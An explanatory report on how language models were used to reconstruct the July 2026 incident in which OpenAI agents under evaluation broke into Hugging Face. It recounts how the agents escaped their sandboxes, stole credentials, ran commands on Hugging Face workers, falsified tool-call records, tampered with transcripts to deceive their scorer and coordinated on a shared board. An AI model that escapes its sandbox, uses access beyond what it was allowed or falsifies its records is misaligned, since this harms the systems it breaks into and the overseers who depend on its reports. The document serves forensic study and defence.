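# Using language models to reconstruct what AI agents did after a security incident

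## Agent action logs and the questions investigators ask of them

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It receives a task, picks an action such as a shell command or a web request, reads the result and picks the next action, often for hours and with nobody approving each step. Sometimes an agent breaks into a computer system or damages one it had permission to work in. Investigators then have to reconstruct the incident, using preserved records to work out what happened, in what order and with what effect.

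Answering these questions by hand is hard because the logs are long and responders have little time. AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in July 2026, and the log that Hugging Face analyzed afterwards held more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). At one minute per event, one person would need about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, to read it. A stolen password or access key keeps working until somebody revokes it, so responders need to know within hours which systems the agent reached and which secrets to replace. Hugging Face had a language model read the log, and reported finishing in hours what would usually take days. This report calls a model used this way an analysis model, to distinguish it from the agent under investigation.

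Investigators ask most of the same questions about an agent as about any intrusion. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) lists who was involved, where the incident occurred and how it unfolded, and stresses that analysts have to follow several lines of inquiry, each of which supplies a different part of the answer. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes an additional question for agents, which is how what the agent did differed from what its user requested, knew or intended.

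### Three kinds of record

An agent action log is a time-ordered record of the agent's commands and tool calls, their results and, if it was saved, the agent's written reasoning. A transcript is the full saved record of one run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists a transcript's contents as the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, the tool calls, and the tools' outputs.

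Gruber and Hilgert examined one such system, the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, to see what an investigator could recover from its disk. Each tool call in an OpenClaw transcript has an identifier, the name of the tool and the arguments. A later entry repeats the identifier and adds the output, an error flag and a timestamp, so an investigator can match every call to its result without guessing. Shell commands may also have a duration and an exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes (by convention, zero for success).

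OpenClaw's transcripts include whatever reasoning the model's provider returns, which for the current flagship Claude and Gemini models is only a summary. They don't include the context, meaning the exact text the model was given when it chose an action. OpenClaw also keeps separate runtime logs, which investigators can check against the transcript. A tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript may be a sign of tampering. But OpenClaw's cleanup routine deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, so an investigator who starts more than a day after the incident may have nothing to compare the transcript with.

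Agents can also falsify their own records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports a study of the July incident for the evaluation group METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research. The researchers found some falsified tool-call records in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, all small in scale as far as they could see.

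Even in a trustworthy log, an agent's written reasoning needs to be treated separately from its recorded actions. *NovaFabric* (2026) distinguishes what an agent reports that it reasoned from what the agent and its tools demonstrably did. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* that a tool log can establish which argument the agent submitted and what the tool returned, while the accompanying explanation establishes only what the agent said. Gruber and Hilgert point to studies in which reasoning models frequently failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers.

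Telemetry, the second kind of record, consists of cloud audit logs, network logs, and operating-system records from the affected systems. It is valuable because it is independent of the agent's account. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a research tool built on this principle, which records the network traffic and system calls (requests to the operating system, such as opening a file) of an agent and of every process that runs. If the agent's log contains a download but the network log contains no matching traffic, one of the logs is wrong or incomplete.

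*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that telemetry recorded at system boundaries usually carries little information about the agent. Investigators therefore have to work out afterwards which agent, and which step in its work, produced each connection or file access. Few of the logging methods compared in the review combine records from inside the agent with records from outside it. Few record permissions either, so investigators often have to check old configuration files to find out whether the agent was allowed to take an action.

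Agents also leave traces on third-party services such as rented sandboxes, code hosts and file-sharing sites. In July the agents worked from an outside code sandbox. Hugging Face's investigators retrieved agent logs there and matched them to the platform's own records, according to the company's timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. Other material is found by accident. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes prompt histories and coding sessions that attackers had left exposed online and that researchers at Cisco's Talos group then studied. Logs and histories like these can include information that no victim's system records, such as the instructions a person typed to the agent, but nobody can say how complete they are. Hugging Face's later count of about 17,600 actions includes only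 those it could recover, so the true number may be higher.

### The reconstruction tasks

Hugging Face named four products of its analysis: a timeline, indicators of compromise (observable traces of an intruder, such as an address or a file hash), a map of the credentials touched, and a separation of genuine impact from decoy activity. Producing these takes six tasks. Some are mechanical, meaning that a deterministic check can do them. Such a check is a fixed rule or script, such as an exact match or a table join, that gives the same result on every run. Other tasks need inference, and most are a mixture.

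Investigators first decode and normalize the log entries. Decoding is necessary because attackers compress, encrypt and split their commands. Undoing a known encoding is mechanical, but recognizing an unknown one takes inference, and Hugging Face used a model to decipher most of the encrypted payloads. Having the model write a decoding script is safer than having it write out the decoded text, because anyone can rerun the script. Normalizing means converting entries from different sources into common fields such as time, actor, action, target and result. Four of the five normalization methods in Wang and colleagues' comparison apply fixed rules. The fifth uses a language model and handles changing formats better, but its success rate can fall as the events become more varied. Even in a common field, "success" may mean in one log that the tool ran and in another that the command achieved its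 purpose.

Investigators then group the entries into episodes. Entries that share a session or process identifier can be grouped mechanically, but grouping by purpose (such as "attempts to reach the database") takes judgement. Hugging Face sorted its 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. A different analyst or model might have grouped the actions differently, so a count such as "the agent made 40 attempts" depends on the grouping as well as the log.

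Investigators can put events in order by sorting their timestamps if every entry has one and the clocks agree, but often these conditions aren't met. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the team had to reconstruct them. When timestamps are missing or unreliable, investigators can infer some of the order from the events themselves, since a result cannot precede its call and an agent cannot use a token before obtaining it.

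Investigators cannot reliably tell which actions succeeded from exit codes, error flags and web status codes alone. An exit code of zero, for example, means only that the program reported no error. Fortune (2026) quotes an observer of the July attack who noticed that every destructive cloud command the agent issued included "DryRun=True", a setting for simulating an action without performing it. A script that searched the log for deletion commands would have listed deletions that never happened. Most of the agents' actions in that attack failed. Investigators also have to distinguish failed attempts from decoys, which are actions meant to distract or mislead them, and they can do this only by judging the purpose of each action.

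A touched credential is a password, key or token that the agent read, copied, used or could have read. Reading, copying and using tend to leave log entries, and a script can search for the known formats of keys or match file accesses against an inventory of secrets. A credential that the agent could have read but didn't leaves no entry, so if the agent gained administrator rights on a machine, investigators have to work out what that machine held and what it could reach. The list of touched credentials also goes out of date as their owners revoke them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials and asked on July 20 for help in revoking them, then learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

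Explaining an agent's intent always requires inference. Gruber and Hilgert separate these explanations from the factual record of what the agent did and when, and sort each action into one of four classes: directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. When an OpenClaw agent delegates work to a subagent, the subagent's transcript records the parent agent's instructions under the role "user", and a reader who takes that label literally will attribute them to a person. An unusual trace also does not imply an unusual request. When asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a notes file instead.

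### Reading a log that is too long for the model

Language models read text in tokens, units of roughly a word or less, and each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. If an entry and its output average 500 tokens together, 17,600 entries contain 8.8 million tokens. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. An analysis model with a window of, for example, one million tokens would have to read logs of this size in parts.

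The simplest remedy is to split the log into parts. However, this may separate a command from its result, or the entry where the agent reads a key from the entry, thousands of lines later, where it uses the key under another name. Each part then looks harmless by itself. Overlapping the parts helps keep commands with their results but does little to connect entries that far apart.

Next the model summarizes each part, and then summarizes the summaries until the whole fits. Wang and colleagues call this arrangement hierarchical; in a sequential one, the model carries running notes from one part to the next. Summaries tend to keep what is frequent and drop what is rare, even when a single line with a password matters more than 500 failed connection attempts. They also lose precision, turning "tried to open the archive" into "accessed the archive" and an exact address into "an external server".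 These losses compound with each layer. If every layer keeps 95 percent of the details that matter, and the losses are independent, three layers keep about 86 percent. With running notes, an early mistake ("the agent now has administrator rights") affects how the model interprets everything after it.

An analysis model can also delegate parts of the job to sub-agents, which are further model calls, each with its own context window. The coordinating model sees only their reports, so it can't tell from them which log entries a sub-agent overlooked. Wijk and colleagues relied on nested trees of sub-agents and found errors that they had missed for some time. Their analysis model also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

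Filtering uses the least computation of any method because the model reads only the entries that a search selects as relevant. The model never sees entries the search misses. For example, a search for the word "password" will not find a password in encoded form.

With all of these methods, attaching the original entry's identifier to every statement in every summary lets a person check the statement against the entry. This precaution catches distortions much better than omissions, because a missing fact has no identifier to follow.

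### Five errors and two measures

The table sets out the errors that matter most in a reconstruction. The log lines are made up for illustration.

| Error | Log line | Faulty finding |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | `02:14 cat /run/secrets/db_password → exit 0` | The list of touched credentials lacks the database password. |
| Wrong order | `03:31 +02:00 token read; 02:10 UTC token used` | The agent used the token before reading it, so it had another source. |
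| Wrong link | `GET /repo-a → 403 denied; GET /repo-b → 200 OK` | The agent downloaded repo-a. |
| Invented event | `ls /backups → 3 files` | The agent copied three backup files to an outside server. |
| Overstated certainty | `POST /upload 40 MB → timeout` | No data left the network. |

In the wrong-order line, 03:31 is in a time zone two hours ahead of UTC, so it is 01:31 UTC and the reading came first. In the last line, because of the timeout, the right finding is that the log cannot show whether the server received the file.

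Invented events are the clearest case of hallucination, which is fluent model output that the input contradicts or does not support. A language model writes by producing likely continuations. Accounts of intrusions often describe an attacker finding files and then stealing them, so a model given a log that ends when the files are found may add a theft that the log does not record. The wording of the question can make this more likely. Jajodia and colleagues found training exercises with a question about which address was responsible for a port scan (a sweep for open network services). The question presumed that a scan had taken place, so they changed it to ask first whether there was any evidence of one.

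Precision and recall measure such errors. Precision is the share of reported items that are correct, and recall is the share of items belonging in the report that the model found.

precision = correct items reported ÷ all items reported

recall = correct items reported ÷ all items that belong in the report

Suppose an agent touched 40 credentials and the analysis model lists 36, of which 30 are right. Precision is 30/36, or 83 percent, and recall is 30/40, or 75 percent. The six false entries lead to some needless replacements, but the ten missing credentials are not replaced and still work. Recall therefore matters more for a credential list, although precision still counts, because a model that listed every secret in the company would have 100 percent recall and be useless. Precision matters more for a public statement that customer data was stolen.

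Omissions lower recall, and invented events lower precision. A wrong link usually lowers both, because the report contains a false pairing and lacks the true one. Wrong order may not affect either measure if the scorer compares only lists of events. Overstated certainty may not affect them either, because a statement that goes beyond the evidence can still be true. Yun and colleagues therefore score support separately from correctness.

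Both measures also require ground truth, the known correct answer against which to score a reconstruction. Responders to a real incident don't have it, unlike researchers who stage one. Responders can estimate precision by checking a sample of the findings against the log. To estimate recall, someone has to read a random sample of the log by hand, and even then the estimate doesn't cover actions missing from the surviving records.

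## Hugging Face's reconstruction of 17,600 agent actions

Hugging Face had no ground truth against which to check its reconstruction of the July 2026 intrusion. It published a disclosure on 16 July, three days after the last recorded action, and a technical report with times and commands, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI, which had run the attacking agents, later published its own technical report covering the same period. The differences between these accounts are the best available evidence of how accurate the fast, model-assisted reconstruction was.

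### The intrusion in outline

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a software vulnerability. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are meant to isolate programs from the internet and other systems. The agents escaped through a flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages. They then took over a code-testing service that a third party had left open on the cloud platform Modal, and used it as a base, which Hugging Face calls the launchpad.

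The agents got into Hugging Face through the servers that process users' datasets, which both companies call workers. They used a specially made data file to make a worker return files from its own disk, including secrets. They also used a template injection to make workers run their commands. OpenAI counts 41 workers on which its agents ran code. The agents used the credentials they collected to reach cloud accounts, the internal network and private source code.

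Hugging Face suggested, explicitly as an inference, that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automatic scorer worked. The commands on the launchpad are consistent with either motive.

### From raw log to timeline

The reconstruction depends on the agent logs Hugging Face retrieved from the launchpad while stopping the intrusion. Hugging Face recovered only "some" of the logs, according to a passage of the technical report quoted by Schneier on Security, and they cover only the launchpad. OpenAI's agents also kept files in an account on another storage platform and sent requests through several public web services, and some of that activity may never have passed through the launchpad.

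Hugging Face mapped the entries to shell commands and evaluation submissions. It then matched them with its own records from the dataset-processing nodes, the API (the interface programs use to access the site) and the pods (the units in which its servers run programs). A match is good evidence because an agent that could rewrite the launchpad's log could not as easily rewrite Hugging Face's records. But commands that ran only on the launchpad have no counterpart in those records. This is probably true of much of the activity on the first two days, because the agents had not yet gained a foothold inside Hugging Face.

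Many payloads were unreadable at first because the agents had compressed their data, cut it into chunks and encrypted it with XOR, an operation that combines each byte with a byte of a key and can be reversed with the same key. Hosted models refused much of the work, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that the model helped to recover the encoding scheme and the key, which the agents had leaked across their own logs, and to build an interface for browsing the actions. A plain search of the logs had found 25 percent of the secrets, and decryption raised the number fourfold, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a detailed summary by an IT company.

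Decryption requires the least trust in the model of any step in the pipeline, because mistakes are easy to notice. Data decrypted with the wrong key will not decompress. The agents' message format also included a checksum, a short value computed from the content that normally changes if the content does. Once the key is known, a short script can repeat the decryption.

The 25 percent figure is a share of the secrets that Hugging Face had found by the end, and the total number exposed is unknown. Hugging Face deciphered most of the payloads, but the rest may contain more secrets. If the search after decryption found 80 percent of all the exposed secrets, for example, the plain search found only 20 percent.

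The credential list is harder to judge. One log entry can expose many credentials. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, notes that the agents obtained 136 keys by reading a single secret object. An analysis model that misses this read, or summarizes it as "the agent read a secret", leaves up to 136 keys off the list. ZenML reports that Hugging Face replaced all tokens and credentials, even for clusters (groups of servers managed together) that the agents had not directly accessed. This was prudent, but because the response did not depend on a complete list, outsiders cannot use its success to judge the list's quality.

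The exact number of actions is 17,613, according to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay that accompanies the technical report. The replay divides them into nine phases, and the roughly 6,280 clusters average 2.8 actions each. noze gives the daily counts from the technical report:

| Date (UTC) | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | Taking over the launchpad, setting up a command channel |
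| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading through the clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network, stolen credentials, source code |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | Data theft, persistence, cleanup |

These counts add up to 17,613. The replay marks a spike on the third day, when the agents averaged more than five actions a minute over the full 24 hours.

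The claim that the analysis took hours instead of days is plausible but loosely defined. The disclosure doesn't say when the analysis started or how many hours it took, and "days" is an estimate of how long such work usually takes, since nobody reconstructed the same log by hand. The last recorded action was on Monday 13 July and the disclosure came out on Thursday 16 July, so Hugging Face's first analysis of the full log, including the failed start with hosted models, took at most about three days. This is fast for 17,000 events, though some of the analysis changed over the next eleven days.

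### What changed between 16 and 27 July

| Subject | 16 July | 27 July | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry route | Two ways of running code on a worker | One way of reading files without running code, and one way of running code | Correction |
| Dates | Detected "earlier this week"; spread over a weekend | 9 July 02:28 to 13 July 14:14 UTC, about two and a half days of it inside Hugging Face | New detail |
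| Number of actions | More than 17,000 | About 17,600 | Greater precision |
| Attacker | Autonomous agents, model unknown | OpenAI models in an ExploitGym evaluation | New information from outside |
| Customer data | Assessment still under way | Five datasets, plus metadata about search queries | New information |

The entry route is the only clear correction between Hugging Face's 16 July and 27 July accounts. The first described two "code-execution paths": a dataset loader that runs remote code and a template injection. The second kept the template injection but described the other path as a file read. Elastic, a security software company, describes the technical report as clarifying the two routes, but the change affects where investigators should look for the start of the breach. Reading a file through a normal dataset request starts no suspicious program on the worker, so an investigator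 who searched for the agents' first command would date the breach too late.

OpenAI's table of events indicates roughly how much too late the starting point was. A worker first returned its secrets at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the first command ran on a worker at 16:07. Hugging Face's production credentials were on a message board shared by the agents by 05:04, eleven hours before that command. A list of touched credentials that started from the first command would have missed these, unless the agents took them again later. It is unclear whether a model or a person made the original mistake.

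Hugging Face learned the attacker's identity from outside its analysis. On 16 July it wrote that it did not know which model had powered the agents, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight. Four days later OpenAI contacted the company about stolen credentials, and Hugging Face reported that it had found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. The hostname was a strong clue, but it is unknown whether anyone had noticed it before OpenAI made contact. Not naming an attacker on 16 July was still defensible, because a hostname in a log can belong to a victim or a relay as easily as to the attacker.

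Other statements from 16 July were true but gave a more favourable picture than the later report. The disclosure described the software supply chain as "verified clean". The technical report confirmed this for published packages and container images, but said that the agents had obtained write access to internal repositories. The disclosure also credited AI-assisted detection with discovering the attack. According to ZenML's summary of the later report, the detection system did not rate the alert as critical or page the on-call team, which delayed the responders. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns that finding no tampered packages does not prove that nobody could have tampered with them, and that data may have been taken even though the reviewed logs show no bulk extraction. He thinks the first notice's uncertainty about customer data was appropriate at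 the time.

One finding differs between copies of the technical report. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian's post of extracts on a discussion site, Hugging Face states that the agents accessed challenge solutions "stored in five datasets". In the version that Schneier on Security quoted on 3 August, the names and files of the five datasets only "suggest a connection" to the challenges and their solutions. This second wording, apparently the later one, makes a weaker claim that names and file listings can support. The first requires somebody to have established what the files contained, and is a small example of overstated certainty in a document that people had presumably read closely before publication.

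The rest of the first account reappears in the technical report, including the dataset pipeline as the entry point, the theft of cloud and cluster credentials, the spread over the weekend and the command channel on public services. This agreement is encouraging but a weak test of the account, because the same company produced both versions from much of the same evidence and with the same analysis model.

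### Whether the agents left decoys

The disclosure's most ambitious claim is that the analysis let Hugging Face "separate genuine impact from decoy activity". It gives no example or count of decoys and does not explain how they were identified.

By 27 July, Hugging Face was describing the noise differently. In the extracts that skybrian posted, most of the actions "went nowhere", and thousands of failed attempts hid the path that worked. This describes trial and error, which can fill a log with useless entries even when the agent doesn't mean to mislead anybody.

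A third document, *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists invented log artifacts and repeated actions among the signs of an AI-driven attack. According to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, the post-mortem found that the agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, most likely because parallel copies lost track of one another. They also issued malformed and pointless commands and filled logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text. All of this could look like a smokescreen to someone who assumes a single, competent attacker. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, writes in a commentary published by SANS, a security training organization, that the agents fabricated evidence at volume "without meaning to".

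OpenAI's findings support the same conclusion. Its models sometimes erased or tampered with their outputs and message logs, but they did this to deceive the evaluator about their cheating, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, but Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents researched ways to falsify their transcripts because they expected the scorer to check them. Encrypting the payloads concealed information and made the investigation harder, but it didn't create a false trail.

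"Decoy activity" was most likely an early label for failed attempts, repetitions and leftover code. The 17,613 actions may include a few real decoys, but neither the disclosure nor the detailed summaries of the technical report identify one. The wording of the request to the model could have contributed if it implied that there were decoys, as the training question about a port scan implied that there had been a scan. Hugging Face has not published that wording.

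NeuralTrust, a security vendor, exaggerated the phrase, writing that the agent had generated decoy activity "specifically designed to slow down the forensic investigation". Nothing in the disclosure supports the claim that the activity had this purpose. In the same passage, NeuralTrust described the 17,000 recorded events as 17,000 automated attacks, although many were searches, file reads or setup steps.

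Hugging Face also had difficulty establishing the genuine impact of code the agents left behind, because its analysis could not reliably separate harmless code from dangerous code. The agents had scattered code from the benchmark across the company's systems, and it closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, the team struggled to tell the two apart and rebuilt systems wherever there was doubt. Lee puts the rebuilt share at roughly a third of the infrastructure. ZenML describes the rebuilding of core clusters as an additional precaution, so uncertainty about the code may not have been the only reason.

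### Where victim and operator agree

On 20 July, before the two companies knew they were investigating the same incident, their evidence happened to match. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that came from files in the storage account the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and come across the same account. The two teams, working from different records, had also found the same server name.

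This match is the best outside check on Hugging Face's credential list, but it covers only two credentials. OpenAI takes it to mean that Hugging Face had detected the theft of both. But by 16 July Hugging Face had also begun a broader precautionary replacement of secrets, which would have covered many credentials whether or not the analysis model had listed them. OpenAI does not give the total number of Hugging Face credentials in the files. Without that total, the match supports the list's precision but can't be used to estimate its recall.

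The later technical reports agree on much more. Both describe the launchpad on Modal, the file read followed by the template injection, the public datasets used to pass commands and results, the use of Hugging Face's private network from the launchpad on 12 July, and a pull request (a proposed code change) that nobody merged. OpenAI's account therefore supports the corrected entry route. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report, as Fortune noted, and had it available when writing its own. However, OpenAI also held records that Hugging Face lacked, and it engaged the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings.

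The two accounts agree less closely on the details. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's report, the agents were running commands on the launchpad as root, the account with full control of a machine, from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first code execution there at 08:30 and the first confirmed root access at 11:34, seven and a half hours after Hugging Face's time. Investigators can only report the first events they find, so the actual ones may have been earlier. Hugging Face probably has the better evidence on this point, since it held logs from the machine. OpenAI's own table also lists the agents sharing full instructions for exploiting the service at 03:32, which fits the earlier time better.

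OpenAI and Hugging Face give similar figures for how long the agents took to get from running code on one worker to administrative access across several clusters, but their timelines seem to differ on when the agents gained that access. OpenAI's figure is under 13 hours, and Hatagale's summary of the Hugging Face report gives about 13. But OpenAI dates the first command on a worker to 16:07 on 11 July, and noze reports that Hugging Face dates the theft of a credential with administrator rights over several clusters to 22:43 that evening, less than seven hours later. OpenAI may be counting up to the following morning, when agents created new pods in two further clusters.

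The companies also describe the extent of the access differently. Hatagale reports that the agents had administrator rights on two clusters within one second of using the stolen credential. OpenAI's report lists administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, which it says the agents used for a read-only inventory, and a privileged pod in another. Perhaps Hugging Face recorded what the credential permitted and OpenAI recorded what the agents did with it. Both are legitimate measures of impact, but a report that doesn't specify which one it uses will seem wrong when compared with a report that uses the other.

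The accounts conflict more sharply on the source code. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face found no unauthorized commits, branches or workflow changes. OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository, opened a draft pull request and triggered an automated workflow that sent a signal over the network, after which the branch was deleted. Both statements could be true if Hugging Face reviewed only what remained in the repositories afterwards, but not if it reviewed everything that had happened. OpenAI also reports that agents downloaded four private code repositories. This does not contradict Hugging Face's statement about five datasets, which concerns only customer content, but it means the five datasets were not the full loss.

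OpenAI's records also cover earlier events and more agents. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated work used exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository on the platform and run a relay there. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion, but it was an unauthorized use of the platform that came before the first action in the recovered log, on 9 July. Hugging Face's report describes the attacker as "the agent", but in OpenAI's account the same events involved many agents in separate evaluation runs, which shared credentials and techniques on a message board in OpenAI's network. Hugging Face had no access to that board, and no analysis model could have recovered its contents from the launchpad's log.

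### What Hugging Face has not published

The disclosure and the summaries by noze, ZenML and Hatagale describe the tools and results of the analysis in some detail, but give readers almost no way to measure its quality. They give no error rates for the timeline, the credential list or the classification of actions. They do not include the prompts or explain the rule for clustering actions. They also do not give the share of findings that people checked against the log, or the share of launchpad entries that had a match in Hugging Face's own records. None of them compares the analysis with a manual reconstruction, even of a single day.

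A single accuracy figure would not have shown whether the model found the exfiltration actions, meaning those that moved data out. Hatagale counts 56 of them, or about 0.3 percent of the total. A program that labeled no action as exfiltration would miss all 56 and still be 99.7 percent accurate. An ordinary spot check would have little chance of exposing the failure, because a random sample of 300 actions would contain, on average, one of the 56. To measure recall for exfiltration, Hugging Face would have had to read in full the stretches of the log where it was most likely, or compare the model's list with network records.

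Outsiders cannot do this work themselves. The replay shows representative commands, and Hugging Face has removed or generalized the credentials, hostnames and indicators of compromise. That is reasonable after a break-in, but it prevents anyone from tracing a finding to the original entry. In its review of the technical report, noze listed independent forensic confirmation among the open questions.

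Later work has shown that the July accounts were incomplete. In September, a group of researchers searched the public traces that the agents had left on other websites. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports many previously unknown agent behaviors.

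## The METR and Redwood investigation of a thousand agent transcripts

Wijk and colleagues studied the July intrusion from the attackers' side. OpenAI gave them the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' message board, none of which Hugging Face had. Unlike Hugging Face, the team also published a long account of the mistakes its analysis models made.

### Six days at OpenAI

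Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, joined them on contract. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

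OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of key actions, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehavior. The agreement excluded the extent of the security breach, so the team did not list the credentials touched or assess the damage. It relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the break-in. Its work is therefore evidence about how well analysis models reconstruct events and motives, but it provides little evidence about how well they compile lists of credentials.

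The team had about 1,300 transcripts, each from one agent's run, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. The entries, most of them fragments of files, made up more than 70,000 messages and files. Nearly all of the analysis used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted messages by project. OpenAI's filters against hacking requests interfered at first, much as refusals had slowed Hugging Face, until OpenAI let the team use the model without the filters.

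The work cost about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the total also includes work on the message board and many repeated readings. OpenAI raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If the average transcript had five million tokens, the model could read the whole set in about 16 minutes at the higher limit and in under three hours at the lower one. Human review was the bottleneck, because the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages about what they read and three investigators had to decide which of those pages to believe.

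### What the models did and what people checked

The team searched the transcripts mainly through twelve sweeps of the full set. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript, looking for one kind of behavior, such as deceiving people or deleting messages. For each stretch of transcript that fit in its context window, the model had to list the relevant entries, explain what was happening in each, and rate its importance from 1 to 5 with a justification. Another analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, returned to some of the transcripts, and wrote up how common the behavior was and which cases stood out.

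Each hit pointed to a specific entry that a person could look up. The random selection also kept the write-up from relying only on the most dramatic cases. But the agent drew this selection from entries the sweep had flagged, so it could reveal false alarms but not entries the sweep had missed.

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the team tried to make the analysis agents set out their arguments and evidence clearly enough for a person to judge, and checked the most important claims by hand. The team did not publish a list of those claims. The investigators read many messages and parts of many transcripts, but analysis agents had picked out most of the parts they read. For three of the twelve sweeps, including the one for agents evading security checks, the investigators had little time to use the results of the final run.

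The team concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the automatic scorer, a different motive from the one Hugging Face inferred. Analysis agents tagged the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in task solutions or other agents' runs in 89. An analysis agent then judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or runs for about 30 percent. The team didn't have time to inspect these labels carefully and considered the two motives hard to separate in many cases, so its conclusion depends partly on a model's judgment of ambiguous cases. Another reason for the conclusion is that the agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers before they attacked Hugging Face, so they had less reason to steal those answers.

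The team tested its reconstruction of times much more thoroughly. An analysis agent wrote a script to collect every tool result that revealed the real time, and the team estimated the times of other actions by spacing them evenly between the known times. To measure the error, the team hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbors. Over about 139,000 such trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the trials overrepresented the parts of the transcripts where times are easy to estimate. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the reconstructed times were within seconds or a few minutes of those.

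Errors of this size hardly affect an account of which day the agents broke in, but they can change the conclusion about who did something first. One transcript seemed to show an agent falsifying a record before the message board existed. The team now thinks this was a mistake, perhaps because the estimated time was far off or the transcript was out of order.

Sorting messages by fixed text patterns was deterministic but not always accurate. Analysis agents wrote most of the patterns, and the team isn't fully confident that the patterns match what it intended. One search looked for messages sent by "trip-wires", scripts that agents left behind to report on the scorer. It returned 351 results, most of them probably false positives.

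### The documented errors

Several of the errors were omissions. An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the team didn't notice for some time. The first sweep for deception missed the falsified tool-call records entirely. During the second visit, an analysis agent tried to find out who wrote 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and identified three authors. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more carefully and identified six, so the first search had a recall of 50 percent at best. The sample is tiny, but this is one of the few cases where two searches of the same evidence allow any estimate of recall.

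The analysis agents also invented findings. One reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The team asked another to look for anything interesting, and it made some real discoveries about conflicts between agents but also many claims that did not hold up. A search for agents that had considered alerting a person returned ten hits, of which only three to six were genuine.

In some cases the problem was the definition given to the model. One sweep, in which the model seems to have applied its instructions narrowly, found that at least 20 percent of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50 percent, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other kinds of tampering with the scorer. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who saw only the first would get a very different impression of the agents from one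 who saw only the second.

Greenblatt writes that the outputs were often overconfident and that the analysis agents struggled to understand what had happened. In the published examples, this is clearest where an attempt could be mistaken for a completed action. In one episode, an agent seemed to decide to sacrifice its own task to benefit the others, but the analysis agent's account did not make clear whether it had confirmed that the agent did so. The investigators had left OpenAI's offices by the time they used the episode, so they could not check. A database of messages built from the transcripts had a similar problem. It contained about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, far more than the board, and the team suspects that much of the excess came from messages that agents had tried and failed to post. Without the copy of the board for comparison, the investigators might have mistaken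 the larger number for a more complete count.

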